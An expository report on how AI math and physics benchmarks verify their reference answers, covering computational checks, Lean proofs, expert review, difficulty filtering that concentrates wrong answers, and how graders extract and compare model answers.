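The software can also be wrong. Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2026), in *ASyMOB*, report that WolframAlpha returned a wrong value for one of their limits. They also wrote the number 1 as five complicated expressions, and SymPy failed to recognise two of them as 1. They therefore use both simplification and a numerical test to decide whether two formulas are equal. In the numerical test, they substitute random numbers for the variables five times and accept the formulas as equal if the values agree to within 0.002%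 each time.

Simulation estimates the answer by random sampling. If a writer draws a million random strings of length 12 and multiplies the share of valid ones by 4,096, the estimate will have a standard error of about 1.1, so it will usually fall within two or three of 322. That is accurate enough to rule out 377, the count if the first and last positions aren't neighbours, but not to distinguish 322 from 321. Because the error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, a standard error of 0.1 would take about 120 million strings. At length 60, a million random strings would contain only about three valid ones, too few for a useful estimate.

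### When the code agrees with a wrong answer

All of these checks compare one calculation with another. If the same person wrote both, they may share a mistake. Suppose the writer of the string question thinks of the circle as a bracelet that can be turned over. The writer derives a formula that treats mirror images as the same and gets 26. The writer's program also compares each string with its reversal and prints 26. The two methods give the same count at every length, so the writer stores 28,846,545,015 as the answer for length 60. But the question mentions only rotations, so a model that answers 57,690,911,721 is right and gets no credit.

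More computing won't reveal a mismatch between the question's wording and the calculation. It also won't reveal a missing convention, such as the energy scale in the CritPt challenge on the honeycomb model, because the author's program would contain the author's convention. A better test is to have a second person write a program from the question text alone.

Even separately written programs can fail on the same case. Joseph Myers raised this problem in *FrontierMath: Formalising Benchmark Problems* (2024), a Lean community chat thread about translating the benchmark's problems into formal statements in the proof language Lean. He pointed out that for a complicated programming task, the tests, the formal specification and the code may all miss the same edge case, quite possibly because the original description doesn't mention it. The circle of length 1 is an edge case of this kind.

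A writer can also make a mistake when copying a correct formula into a program. A closely related formula uses the Möbius function μ(d), which takes only the values −1, 0 and 1, in place of φ(d). It counts only the arrangements without a repeating pattern. A writer who types the wrong function name gets 300/12 = 25 for length 12 and 57,690,848,870 for length 60. Both are whole numbers, so the divisibility check doesn't catch the error, and the answer for length 60 has the right size and the right first five digits. Rerunning the program gives the same number. The reference answer will be wrong unless the writer catches the mistake by testing the program at length 12.

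### Answers computed from a template

Some newer benchmarks use code to produce reference answers as well as to check them. *SymPyBench* (Imani, Moon and colleagues, 2026) contains 15,045 university-level physics questions built this way. A language model turned each textbook problem into a template with variable inputs, recorded the expected answer and wrote a Python program to calculate it. The program stayed in the dataset if it reproduced the recorded answer from the original numbers, which it did for about 88% of problems. New questions came from changing the inputs, typically by 20% to 50%, and rerunning the program to get the new answers. A units library called Pint helped prevent unit mix-ups.

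For multiple-choice questions with formulas as options, the model also had to write the answer as an algebraic expression. Imani and colleagues compared this expression with the program on about 20 random sets of inputs. This is a stronger test than the check on the program itself, which used only the original numbers. For example, a program that doesn't square a time still gives the right result if the original time is one second.

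Changing the inputs can also make a question physically impossible. One example in the paper asks for the electric field near a nucleus with 1.3 protons. The program multiplies the charge of a proton by 1.3 and returns a field of about 1.7 × 10¹² volts per metre. A model can still calculate the expected number, so the flaw may not affect scores. However, reviewers missed it even though they were meant to check every problem by hand.

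A small change to the inputs of another printed example would cause a more serious error. An electric winch draws 17.4 amperes at 114 volts, or 1,983.6 watts, and uses 1,891.6 watts to lift a weight of 4,760 newtons. The question asks for the motor's resistance, assuming the remaining 92 watts become heat in the motor. If the weight were 5,000 newtons, only 5% more, lifting it would take 1,987 watts, which is more than the motor consumes. The program would then return a resistance of about −0.01 ohms, because it doesn't check that the result is positive. Even with the printed inputs, the program's formula gives 0.304 ohms, while the stated answer is 0.31.

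In mathematics, a writer can make the general version of a problem first and derive special cases from it. Shalyt and colleagues started with 100 seed problems, 55 from existing collections and 45 new ones. One is the limit of (2 tan(x/2)/x)^(3/x²) as x approaches 0, which is e^(1/4). They added constants A, B and C by hand so that the limit becomes A × e^(C/4). An algorithm then removed some constants, replaced others with random numbers or inserted expressions that simplify to 1. With A = 17 and C = 57, for example, the answer is 17 × e^(57/4). The full set has 35,368 problems.

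This method removes the risk of separate human errors in thousands of answers, but it copies any error in a seed into the problems made from it, about 350 per seed on average. Setting all the constants to 1 should give the original answer. This is a useful check, but it wouldn't expose a wrong general answer such as A × e^(BC/4), which also becomes e^(1/4).

SymPy solves all 100 seed problems but only 39.2% of the full set. Shalyt and colleagues attribute the perfect score to selection, since they had validated every seed with computer algebra. If a benchmark's writers keep only the answers that software can confirm, the benchmark will contain too few problems that the software can't help with.

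### Reference values for unsolved problems

High-precision calculation can provide a reference value even when nobody knows the exact answer. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in HorizonMath, a set of 113 mostly unsolved problems. Many ask for a closed form of a constant that mathematicians know only as an integral or an infinite series. The benchmark computes the constant to many digits from that definition. A proposed formula must match 20 digits, or all the verified digits if there are fewer.

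In one problem, an integral from a physics calculation equals about 1.77425. GPT-5.4 Pro proposed the formula Γ(1/4)²/(8√π) + Γ(3/4)²/√π, where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of factorials to non-whole numbers. The formula matched the reference value to 140 digits. The reference value came from the integral itself, so it didn't depend on how the formula was derived.

Matching digits are still not a proof, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A 20-digit rule, for example, would wrongly accept g¹²⁰ as a whole number. Such coincidences are rare when a formula is short and nobody has fitted it to the digits, and with 140 matching digits, one is very unlikely here. The paper also proves the formula by deriving it from known identities for elliptic integrals.

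A bigger problem in practice is that a response can match the number without answering the question. A program that evaluates the integral numerically gets every digit right but doesn't give a closed form. HorizonMath therefore uses a language model to look for forbidden methods. The language model rejected 43 of GPT-5.4 Pro's answers that had passed the numerical comparison, and only eight of GPT-5.4 Pro's solutions were accepted in total. Because the language model can make mistakes, experts also checked all six new results from the benchmark.

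Other HorizonMath problems ask for an object instead of a number, such as three 10-by-10 Latin squares with a specified relationship to one another. These problems need no reference answer, because a program can test every required property exactly.

### Answers with a formal proof

The strictest way to check a reference answer is a proof in Lean. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RePro*, use such proofs to create new versions of problems from the older collections GSM8K and MATH. Their method works as follows:

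1. A language model rewrites the problem with different numbers and wording, without solving it, and then screens the result for ambiguities and contradictions.
2. Another model translates the new problem into a Lean statement that includes the answer.
3. The first model compares the statement with the wording three times. All three verdicts must be positive.
4. A third model gets up to three attempts to prove the statement, and Lean checks each proof.
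5. The first answer-extraction step copies the answer from the verified proof, and a final step confirms that it is the quantity the problem asks for.

Problems that fail at any stage don't enter the dataset. Every reference answer in the resulting set was correct. Three earlier rewriting methods, which had no formal proofs, produced correct answers for 80% to 87% of their MATH problems. Human auditors, who didn't see the automatic verdicts, checked 2,400 problems from all four methods and agreed with every verdict.

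The method discards many sound problems. It kept 88.3% of the GSM8K problems and 59.2% of the MATH problems, but only 33.7% at the hardest MATH level and none of 30 problems from the 2025 AIME. Zhou and colleagues used a small proving model with 8 billion parameters and found that better provers generally kept more problems, so the limit comes partly from computing power and model strength. For now, the method works best on questions that strong models already answer easily.

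A Lean proof can also leave part of the question unchecked, because it proves only the formal statement. One rewritten problem asks the solver to factor 81 − 9y² completely. The formal statement is only that this expression equals 9(3 − y)(3 + y). That factorisation is complete, but the proof doesn't establish this, and Lean would also accept (9 − 3y)(9 + 3y), which is equal but not fully factored. By contrast, the proof for a problem about the smallest possible y covers the whole question, because its formal statement includes both that the value satisfies the condition and that no smaller positive value does.

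RePro relies on a language model to notice such differences. The three comparisons offer less protection than three independent checks would, because the same model is given the same question each time, at a setting that removes most of the randomness. Zhou and colleagues describe this step as a screen and don't claim that it proves the two versions equivalent.

In the Lean users' discussion of FrontierMath, Jason Rute warned that formal translations are often wrong even after careful proofreading. Will Sawin replied that questions with a single number as the answer offer some protection. Most translation errors would change the number, allow several answers or leave none, so finding the formal version's answer and proving it is the only one would be a powerful check. If someone translated the string question and accidentally allowed mirror images, the proof would give 26 instead of the writer's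 31, which would reveal the error. Rute objected that this requires a formal solution as well as a formal question, which is far more work. The check also requires a separate answer to compare against, which RePro lacks for its rewritten problems because their only answer is the one in the Lean statement.

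## Expert review and the selection of hard questions before release

A writer who misreads a question often repeats the mistake in the code that checks the answer, so benchmark organisers ask other specialists to review the drafts. Many organisers also test drafts on AI models and keep only those that the models answer wrongly. This difficulty filter makes a benchmark hard, but it also raises the share of wrong reference answers, because models rarely match them.

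### What a reviewer checks

Some reviewers check the writer's solution, some solve the question without seeing it, and others judge only whether the text is clear and the question hard enough. In the string question, for example, the writer counted mirror images as the same, although the text mentions only rotations. A reviewer who reads only the question will approve it because the text is clear. A reviewer who checks the solution will find the arithmetic correct, and will catch the mistake only by comparing the solution's assumptions with the question's wording. A reviewer who solves the question without seeing the solution will get a number that clearly differs from the writer's.

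Blind solving is less reliable when a question leaves out a convention. CritPt's challenge on the honeycomb model did not specify which operators the interaction strength multiplies. A reviewer who starts with the solution learns the convention there and may not notice that the question omits it. A blind solver finds the gap only if they happen to use the other convention. If two blind solvers each chose between the two conventions at random, at least one would disagree with the writer 75% of the time. Specialists in the same field tend to share conventions, so the real chance is probably lower. A reviewer who judges only clarity could spot the gap within minutes if they know both conventions.

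Reviewers for *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a collection of research-level problems for training models, judged only the clarity of the problem statements. Four doctoral students in mathematics each received about 1,000 problems and reviewed the ones they felt familiar enough with. They rated each statement from 1 to 5 on points such as notation and terminology, and gave 93.5% of the statements full marks for assumptions and well-posedness. Because they picked familiar topics, they may have filled in missing assumptions without noticing.

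### Three review workflows

The CritPt coordinators first spent at least an hour introducing each physicist to language models and the design criteria. The physicist then wrote a problem and a solution, which was often more detailed than a journal paper. According to Zhu and colleagues, the physicist and the coordinators usually revised the draft in at least three rounds, and in up to ten for the most complex problems. They also read models' responses to find ambiguous wording and loopholes. Researchers from closely related areas then reviewed the problem, other physicists checked the derivations, and a science writer edited the text.

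Experts spent more than 40 hours per challenge, or over 2,800 hours on all 71, and still missed the gap in the honeycomb challenge.

Mathematicians reviewed each FrontierMath problem for correctness, ambiguity, difficulty and resistance to guessing. Besiroglu and colleagues also arranged second reviews of a random sample and found errors needing correction in about 1 in 20 problems. They considered this comparable to the error rate of ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled images. But this estimate includes only the errors that second reviewers noticed, so if they noticed half, 1 in 10 problems would be wrong. The estimate was probably far too low, since Epoch AI found errors in 42% of problems in 2026.

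Humanity's Last Exam had far more questions to review, and its reviewers spent much less time on each. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, report more than 70,000 attempted submissions, about 13,000 of which passed the difficulty filter. The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the company trained experts from its Outlier platform to review questions.

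In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, each with a score from 0 ("discard") to 5 ("top-notch") and comments for the writer. The instructions estimated three to five minutes per review. Reviewers did not have to verify the solution if that would take more than five minutes, though they could mark a question "unsure" if the answer didn't convince them. In the second round, organisers and the most thorough first-round reviewers approved the final questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports 6,000 candidate questions between review and final approval.

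On these figures, the first round took between 650 and 3,250 hours for 13,000 questions, about as long as it took to write and review 71 questions for CritPt. In five minutes, a reviewer can notice a vague question or an answer of the wrong type, but can't derive a graduate-level result. Many reference answers therefore probably entered the benchmark without independent verification.

Before release, the organisers had outside experts audit two samples of 200 questions, and the writers could respond to objections. After the first audit, the organisers removed or revised questions with similar faults, such as relying on rounded numbers. They estimated from the second audit that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set. With a sample of 200, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way.

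A reference answer can be correct even when reviewers disagree. In several cases, confirming the answer required something only one reviewer knew of, such as a decades-old paper. In a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the disagreement rate was about 18%. It would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question.

### Pay, prizes and bounties

Writers' pay ranged from nothing to several thousand dollars per question. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 100 research-level questions to which 49 mathematicians contributed without pay, mostly at a three-day workshop.

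| Benchmark | What writers received |
|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500; co-authorship for any accepted question |
| Soohak | $36 to $3,623 per accepted question, up to $20,000 per person |
| ExpertMath | About $600 per package of one problem, up to two easier variants and all solutions |
| Leipzig | No fee; travel and accommodation for external participants |

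Reviewers can cost much less than writers. *ResearchMath-14K* paid $26 per review, while the rate that Son, Yang and colleagues report for ExpertMath comes to about $42,000 for 70 packages, or about $600 each.

Son, Kim and colleagues paid contributors to Soohak at rates that depended on which models failed their questions. There were three gates. The first required small open models to fail, the second medium-sized ones, and the third large ones. Questions that passed the third gate could enter Challenge, the hardest part of the benchmark. The five highest earners, mostly faculty members writing for Challenge, received $68,000 in total. The five people who submitted the most questions were all students, and none of them was among the top earners. They submitted 434 questions in total, mostly for the easiest gate.

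Son, Kim and colleagues concluded that these rates had misaligned the writers' incentives. An original contest-style problem took long to write and was less likely to qualify for the highest rate, so writers saw problems based on research papers as a safer way to earn more. Paying for model failures can also reward careless writers, because a wrong reference answer makes models fail at least as reliably as a hard problem does. The writer can then earn the higher rate unless a reviewer notices the mistake.

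After its initial release, Humanity's Last Exam offered bounties for finding errors until 21 March 2025. The organisers verified each report, with feedback from the question's author where appropriate, and removed the confirmed errors. Besiroglu and colleagues planned to expand FrontierMath's error bounties, but fewer people can check that benchmark because most of its problems are not public.

### How the difficulty filter concentrates wrong answers

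Suppose writers submit 2,000 drafts, and 100 of them (5%) have wrong reference answers. If models never match a wrong reference answer, all 100 pass the filter. Of the 1,900 drafts with correct answers, only those the models fail to solve pass.

| Share of sound drafts that models solve | Sound drafts kept | Wrong drafts kept | Wrong share of kept set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,900 | 100 | 5% |
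| 50% | 950 | 100 | 10% |
| 80% | 380 | 100 | 21% |
| 95% | 95 | 100 | 51% |

In general, if a share e of drafts is wrong and models solve a share s of the sound ones, the wrong share of the kept set is

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − s)).

For e = 0.05 and s = 0.8, this is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.19), or 21%. The writers are equally careful in every row of the table. The wrong share rises only because the filter removes more of the sound questions as models improve.

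The calculation assumes that writers submit each draft once and that nobody corrects it afterwards. If reviewers catch errors after the filter, the share of questions with errors falls. If writers revise a question until the models fail, the share probably rises, because each revision can introduce an error, and an error usually makes the models fail, at which point the writer stops revising.

A model can also make the same mistake as the writer and match a wrong answer, in which case the filter removes a defective question. The filter can let through sound questions that aren't hard. For Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues told reviewers to double-check that the models had answered wrongly, because the automatic comparison sometimes rejected correct answers. In Leipzig, a model that timed out or crashed on three reruns counted as having failed.

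Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam made 70,000 attempts to submit questions, and 13,000 questions reached reviewers. If 5% of the attempts had wrong reference answers and no model matched those answers, 3,500 of the 13,000 questions, or 27%, would have had wrong answers. This is a rough estimate. The actual share is unknown, partly because the attempts may include several versions of the same question.

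*UGMathBench* (2025), a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics with several versions of each problem, examined 300 versions of 100 problems that OpenAI's o1-mini had failed at least once. o1-mini had answered 231 of these versions wrongly. Nineteen versions were defective, for example because they used undefined variables, and no model could solve any of them. Defective versions therefore accounted for 8% of these wrong answers, compared with an estimated 2.7% of the whole benchmark.

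An exact-answer question passed the filter for Humanity's Last Exam only if GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 all answered it incorrectly. If the question had no image, two more models also had to fail. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model answered it correctly. Even so, o1 later scored 8.0% on the finished benchmark. Phan and colleagues attribute such scores to randomness in the models' answers, so one failed attempt doesn't prove that a model can't answer a question.

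Soohak also required models to fail completely at each screening stage, whereas Leipzig accepted a question if at most three of five models solved it. The CritPt team studied model responses but avoided selecting problems based on how one particular model behaved. FrontierMath's reviewers rated difficulty themselves.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most thorough remedy is to have specialists solve every kept question without seeing the writer's solution. *Riemann-Bench* assigned two specialists to each of its 25 problems. Both had to reach the correct answer on their own, and they also checked the wording for ambiguity. A specialist estimated that the benchmark's published sample problem would take 40 to 50 hours to solve. If that is typical, the two specialists' checks of all 25 problems took 2,000 to 2,500 hours in total. At the same rate, checking the 340 problems in Soohak's Challenge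 part would take at least 27,000 hours.

Experts have less work if they solve the questions after the filter rather than before it. In the example where models solve 80% of the sound drafts, experts would solve 480 questions instead of 2,000. If they caught 90 of the 100 wrong answers and the organisers removed those questions, the share of questions with wrong answers would fall from 21% to 2.6%.

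Son, Kim and colleagues considered independent solutions too difficult to obtain for most Challenge problems, so they used models as a partial substitute. When a model's answer differed from the writer's, they asked the writer to solve the question again after a delay. Two reviewers also read the models' solutions and asked for clarification when a convincing solution conflicted with the reference answer. This process led to 87 corrections.

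An outside organisation then examined a random sample and flagged about 5% of the questions. Son, Kim and colleagues treat this figure as an upper bound on the error rate because some flags were misunderstandings. But the true rate could be higher if the reviewers missed many errors, which FrontierMath's similar estimate suggests can happen.

Agreement with models also provides the least support for the answers to the hardest questions. A model independently reaching the writer's answer is good evidence that the answer is correct, but a question could pass Soohak's third gate only if every large open model on the panel had failed to reach that answer.

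Another remedy is to review every question that models miss, preferably after testing a stronger model. Suppose a new model solves 90% of the 380 sound questions in the example, missing 38, and also misses all 100 questions with wrong reference answers. Reviewers would find every wrong reference answer by examining 138 questions instead of 480, and 72% of the 138 would be defective. The reduction is smaller if models still miss much of the benchmark, as when eleven models with three attempts each left 124 of the 340 Challenge problems unsolved.

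Reviewers may also disagree about what went wrong. Ansari and colleagues had physics doctoral students examine 250 questions on which a grader had rejected the model's answer. The students saw the reference solution, the model's response and a preliminary review by an AI system, and attributed each rejection to a benchmark error, a grader error or a model error.

Two students examined 196 of the questions and agreed on 71% of them. The other 56 needed a third review, which brought the total to 502 reviews, about two per question. In 53 of the 56 disputes, one student thought the question or its reference answer was defective and the other did not. Both students had seen the same AI review, so fully independent reviewers might have agreed less often.

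Stump and colleagues checked their questions in several ways. Writers had to supply a full solution after entering their answer, which exposed mistakes in several cases. All contributors could see one another's questions and the models' answers. After the workshop, a language model reviewed every submission and flagged 16 possible problems. This led to 12 wording changes, mostly minor, and the organisers later removed three questions. Further testing led the authors to correct four answers, three of them to the answer that GPT-5.5 Pro had given. They also reviewed the questions that no model had solved.

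By late September 2026, models had matched the reference answer at least once on 99 of the 100 Leipzig questions. Most of the reference answers are probably right, because a model that reaches a hard-to-guess answer without having seen it provides the same kind of check as a blind solver. The evidence is weaker for several questions with only a few possible answers, because three of the models had 20 attempts at each question and could have guessed correctly.

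Organisers can also keep some questions that models solve. Soohak bought 112 of its Challenge problems from ScienceBench, the platform that the Leipzig mathematicians also used. At least one model had solved each of these problems, so the organisers could check whether the model's solution and the writer's used the same core ideas.

In the example, adding 520 solved questions to the 480 kept ones would lower the share with wrong answers from 21% to 10% without correcting any of those answers. The models used for the filter would also have already solved 52% of the new benchmark. Easier questions leave less room to measure progress. The best single-attempt score on the Leipzig questions rose from 44 in May 2026 to 91 in September, when the models also had web search and code execution.

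## Extracting the model's answer and testing exact equality

Grading software can make errors by picking the wrong part of a response as the final answer, or by failing to recognise that the answer equals the reference answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic graders, reports that answer extraction alone can shift scores on MATH by up to 10 percentage points.

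### Finding the answer in the text

Many benchmarks ask the model to end with a fixed phrase or to put its answer in a box, using a command in LaTeX, the standard typesetting language for mathematics. For ASyMOB, Shalyt and colleagues told models to write "The final answer is:" followed by a single LaTeX expression. Their program looks for that phrase first, then for the last box, then for the last displayed formula. Extraction succeeded for 98% of responses. Most of the others contained no usable answer, for example because the model called the problem impossible.

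Programs need such fallbacks because models often ignore instructions about format. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told models to give only the final answer and never show any working. The models still wrote more than 16 tokens about a third of the time. The researchers also graded the responses in two ways, once accepting only the required format and once accepting correct answers in other formats too. Human raters confirmed as correct 98.1% of the answers that the strict method rejected and the looser one accepted.

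A looser search can pick up the wrong number. For GSM8K, *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) looks for the dataset's usual answer marker, a boxed answer or the words "the answer is". If it finds none of these, it takes the last number in the response. If a model answers the string question with "There are 31 arrangements of length 12", this fallback extracts 12 instead of 31.

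Extracting a boxed answer can fail when the answer itself contains braces. In LaTeX, a boxed one-half is `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`, and a program that stops at the first closing brace extracts only `\frac{1`. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) avoids this by matching each opening brace with its closing brace. Its program recovered a readable answer 99.2% of the time, and most of the failures were responses that ran out of tokens before the last box.

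A response can also contain two boxes. For example, a model might box the correct answer, 31, and then also box 26 as the count if mirror images were treated as the same. A program that takes the last box, like the fallback in ASyMOB, marks this response wrong. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) takes the first box after the model's hidden reasoning, so it would mark the response correct. But it would also mark a response wrong if the first box contained a mistake and a later box corrected it.

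Benchmarks also differ in how they count responses without a readable answer. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models* marks them wrong even if the correct value appears in plain text. It does, however, repeat a run once if the hardware fails. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) also counts extraction failures, timeouts and crashes as incorrect, but records them separately from wrong answers.

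Shalyt and colleagues instead excluded responses that their software could not translate into a formula or check. The software translated 96.1% of cases and tested 97.6% of the resulting formulas, so about 6% were excluded. Excluding them can raise a score noticeably. If 600 of 1,000 answers are confirmed correct and 62 cannot be translated or checked, the score is 60% if those 62 count as wrong and 64% if they are excluded.

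### Submitting a function

In FrontierMath, the model submits a Python function that returns an answer of the declared type. Submitting is a separate action, so the software can't grade a number from the model's reasoning as its final answer by mistake.

The model can solve the problem and still lose the point if its function runs too slowly. For the string question at length 60, a function that goes through all 2⁶⁰ strings is correct but would run far beyond the 30-second limit, while one that evaluates the formula finishes almost instantly.

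Small differences between mathematical notation and Python also matter. If the return value is written as 57,690,911,721, with commas, the function returns the four numbers 57, 690, 911 and 721 instead of one. With 3,461,452,808,002, the count for numbered positions, the code doesn't run, because Python doesn't allow a number to begin with zeros, as 002 does. In Python, ^ is an operation on binary digits rather than a power, so 2^60 gives 62.

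A model can also run out of tokens before it answers. Epoch AI warns in its prompt that forcing the model to submit at 660,000 tokens does not guarantee that an answer will arrive before the hard limit. Text the model reads and writes both count towards that limit, so long outputs from its own code also use up tokens.

### Solving first and filling in a template later

For CritPt, the model solves the problem in ordinary text and then copies its answer into a code template. The grader that Zhu and colleagues built ignores text around the code block but is strict about what is inside it. The code may use only a few libraries and has 30 seconds to run, or longer if the physicist who wrote the problem allowed more. There are three main types of answer:

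| Answer type | How the grader checks it |
|---|---|
| Number | Compares it with the reference answer, to 12 significant digits by default if the result is exact |
| Symbolic expression | Tries SymPy's equality test and simplification, then routines written for that expression |
| Python function | Runs it on test cases chosen by physicists, including edge cases |

The 12-digit default allows for small errors from converting exact values into computer decimals. In Python, for instance, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004. Zhu and colleagues ask for a function when a formula is too complicated for SymPy or has too many equivalent forms. A function that passes the tests is right for those inputs but could still be wrong for others.

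The second step gives the model another chance to make a mistake. If it derives (1 − 4p/5)² correctly but leaves out the square when it copies the formula into the template, it scores zero. Only someone who reads the original solution can tell this from a physics error.

### Comparing the answers step by step

After extraction, a rule-based grader has two pieces of text or two Python objects to compare. A careful grader could work as follows:

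1. Remove spaces, dollar signs, a final full stop and formatting commands.
2. Convert each answer into a number, formula, tuple or set.
3. If both answers are integers, compare them exactly.
4. If they are fractions or finite decimals, compare them as fractions. The fractions a/b and c/d are equal if ad = bc, so 12/15 equals 4/5 because 12 × 5 = 15 × 4.
5. If they are formulas, subtract one from the other and simplify. They are equal if the result is 0.
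6. If the simplification doesn't settle the matter, evaluate both formulas at several random values.

One of Shalyt and colleagues' questions has the reference answer √x/2, but the algebra program Mathematica returns e^((log x − 2 log 2)/2). The two are equal for positive x, because e^((log x)/2) is √x and e^(−log 2) is 1/2, so simplifying their difference should give 0.

Random values work well because different formulas rarely agree by chance. Take the correct fidelity from the CritPt task, (1 − 4p/5)², and the wrong formula (1 − p)². Their difference is p(2/5 − 9p/25), which is zero only at p = 0 and p = 10/9, so testing at any other value exposes the error. At p = 0.5, for example, the formulas give 0.36 and 0.25. In general, two different polynomials of degree d in one variable agree at most at d values.

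The test values must cover the range the question allows. The formulas √(x²) and x agree for positive x but differ for negative x, so a grader that tries only positive values would treat them as equal. Indefinite integrals need a special rule because any constant can be added to a correct answer. Shalyt and colleagues accept such an answer if its difference from the reference answer is the same at all five random points.

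The comparison may also end without a result. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), which applies the ASyMOB numerical test to claims in a model's reasoning, distinguishes four outcomes: the claim holds, it fails, the software can't evaluate it, or time runs out. It treats "holds" as numerical agreement, not proof. A benchmark that grades answers only as right or wrong must count undecided cases as one or the other, or settle them another way. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026), for example, sends answers that fail its symbolic check to three model judges.

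The order of the grading steps also matters. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested a grader that first looks for identical text and then allows a relative difference of 0.01% between numbers. It rejected every integer that was off by one when the reference answer was below 10,000, but accepted every one it judged when the reference answer was 10,000 or more. Testing integers for exact equality before applying the tolerance would have prevented these false acceptances.

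For tuples, the grader applies these steps to each position. For sets, order and repetition don't matter, so it looks for each element's match at any position. Requiring every component to match, as CritPt does, compounds grading errors. If a grader accepts a correct component 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it accepts a correct answer with three components only 86% of the time.

The notation for sets and tuples can be ambiguous. For example, (1, 2) can mean an ordered pair or all numbers between 1 and 2, so the grader needs to know the answer type. The same set can also be written in different ways, such as ℝ ∖ {−4} or (−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞) for the IMO-AnswerBench answer "all real numbers except −4".

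### Equal answers that graders reject

A mechanics problem from *PHYBench* (2025), a set of 500 physics problems with formulas as answers, shows how a grader can fail on simple algebra. Three identical balls rest on a smooth surface, held together by a rope, and a fourth sits on top of them. The task is to find the tension in the rope if each ball has weight P. As Ansari and colleagues report, GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), the reference answer was √6P/18, and the grader gave the response a score of 0. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 shows that the two are equal:

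P/(3√6) = √6P/(3 × 6) = √6P/18.

PHYBench's expression-distance score is meant to give partial credit for answers that are nearly right. The program turns each formula into a tree of operations, numbers and symbols. It then counts the fewest nodes it must insert, delete or change to turn the reference tree into the response tree, with a discount for large blocks. The relative distance r is this number divided by the size of the reference tree. The score is 100 if r = 0, 60 − 100r if r is between 0 and 0.6, and 0 if r is larger. In a reference tree with 20 nodes, one wrong coefficient gives r = 0.05 and a score of 55.

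This distance measures how similar two formulas look, so the program must first put them in the same form. Without that step, the distance between the rope answers is large. SymPy writes division as a power of −1, so P/(3√6) has nine nodes unsimplified, while √6P/18 has six. Turning the second into the first takes at least three insertions and one change, because 1/18 doesn't appear in the first. This makes r at least 4/6, or 0.67, and the score 0. SymPy normally rewrites 1/√6 as √6/6 automatically, so the simplification apparently failed on this response.

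Text around a formula can cause similar trouble. In an example from *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), SymPy failed to match two equal probability formulas, one containing 1 + v² and the other v² + 1. The paper attributes this to the order of the terms. But SymPy treats those two sums as identical once it has parsed them, so the cause may have been the differently worded conditions after the formulas. In another example, the imaginary unit i was upright in one answer and italic in the other. *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation* (Yosef, Anschel and colleagues, 2026) also presents failures of symbolic comparison in two popular evaluation frameworks, Lighteval and SimpleRL.

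Commas are ambiguous. In English, 1,984 is a whole number, but in German it is the decimal 1.984. A grader that removes all commas handles the English number correctly but turns the German decimal 0,304 into 304. A grader built to parse lists may split 1,984 into 1 and 984.

A stray comma makes such a grader reject every correct response to one question in OlympiadBench, a collection of olympiad-level problems. The question asks for y in the equation log₂ x − 2 log₂ y = 2. The dataset's worked solution correctly ends with y = ½√x, but the stored final answer is "½, √x", which is two separate values. Shalyt and colleagues found this benchmark error while collecting problems for ASyMOB.

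Large integers can change when software stores them as floating-point numbers, the usual computer format for decimals. This format represents every whole number exactly up to 2⁵³, or 9,007,199,254,740,992. Just above that, it can represent only even numbers, and the gaps widen as the numbers grow.

The string question reaches this limit at length 77, where the count for numbered positions is 12,360,848,946,698,171. Converting this count to a floating-point number gives 12,360,848,946,698,172. Since 12,360,848,946,698,173 converts to the same number, a grader that converts both the reference answer and the response would accept a response that is too high by one or two. If only the response is a floating-point number, the grader rejects a correct answer. This can easily happen with a submitted function, because Python's ordinary division returns a floating-point number even when the result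 is whole. Python's integers have no such limit, so the grader should keep whole numbers as integers throughout.

### How often graders reject correct answers

Rule-based graders rarely accept a wrong answer, but they often reject correct ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured this for three widely used graders, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's responses to problems from four mathematics datasets and one general science dataset, WebInstruct-Verified. To determine which responses were correct, the study used GPT-4o's verdicts, which closely matched those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. The table shows the share of correct answers that each grader rejected.

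| Grader | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 8% | 14% | 11% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14% | 42% |
| Hugging Face Math-Verify | 5% | 6% | 5% | 12% | 53% |

VERL mainly compares text. The other two can interpret LaTeX, but even they rejected about half of the correct science answers. Avoiding some of these rejections takes more than algebra. In one problem, the reference answer was an angle of π/4 and the model answered 45°, which is the same angle in degrees instead of radians. In another, the reference answer used the symbol C with indices n and 4 for the number of ways to choose four items from n, and the model wrote out n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24.

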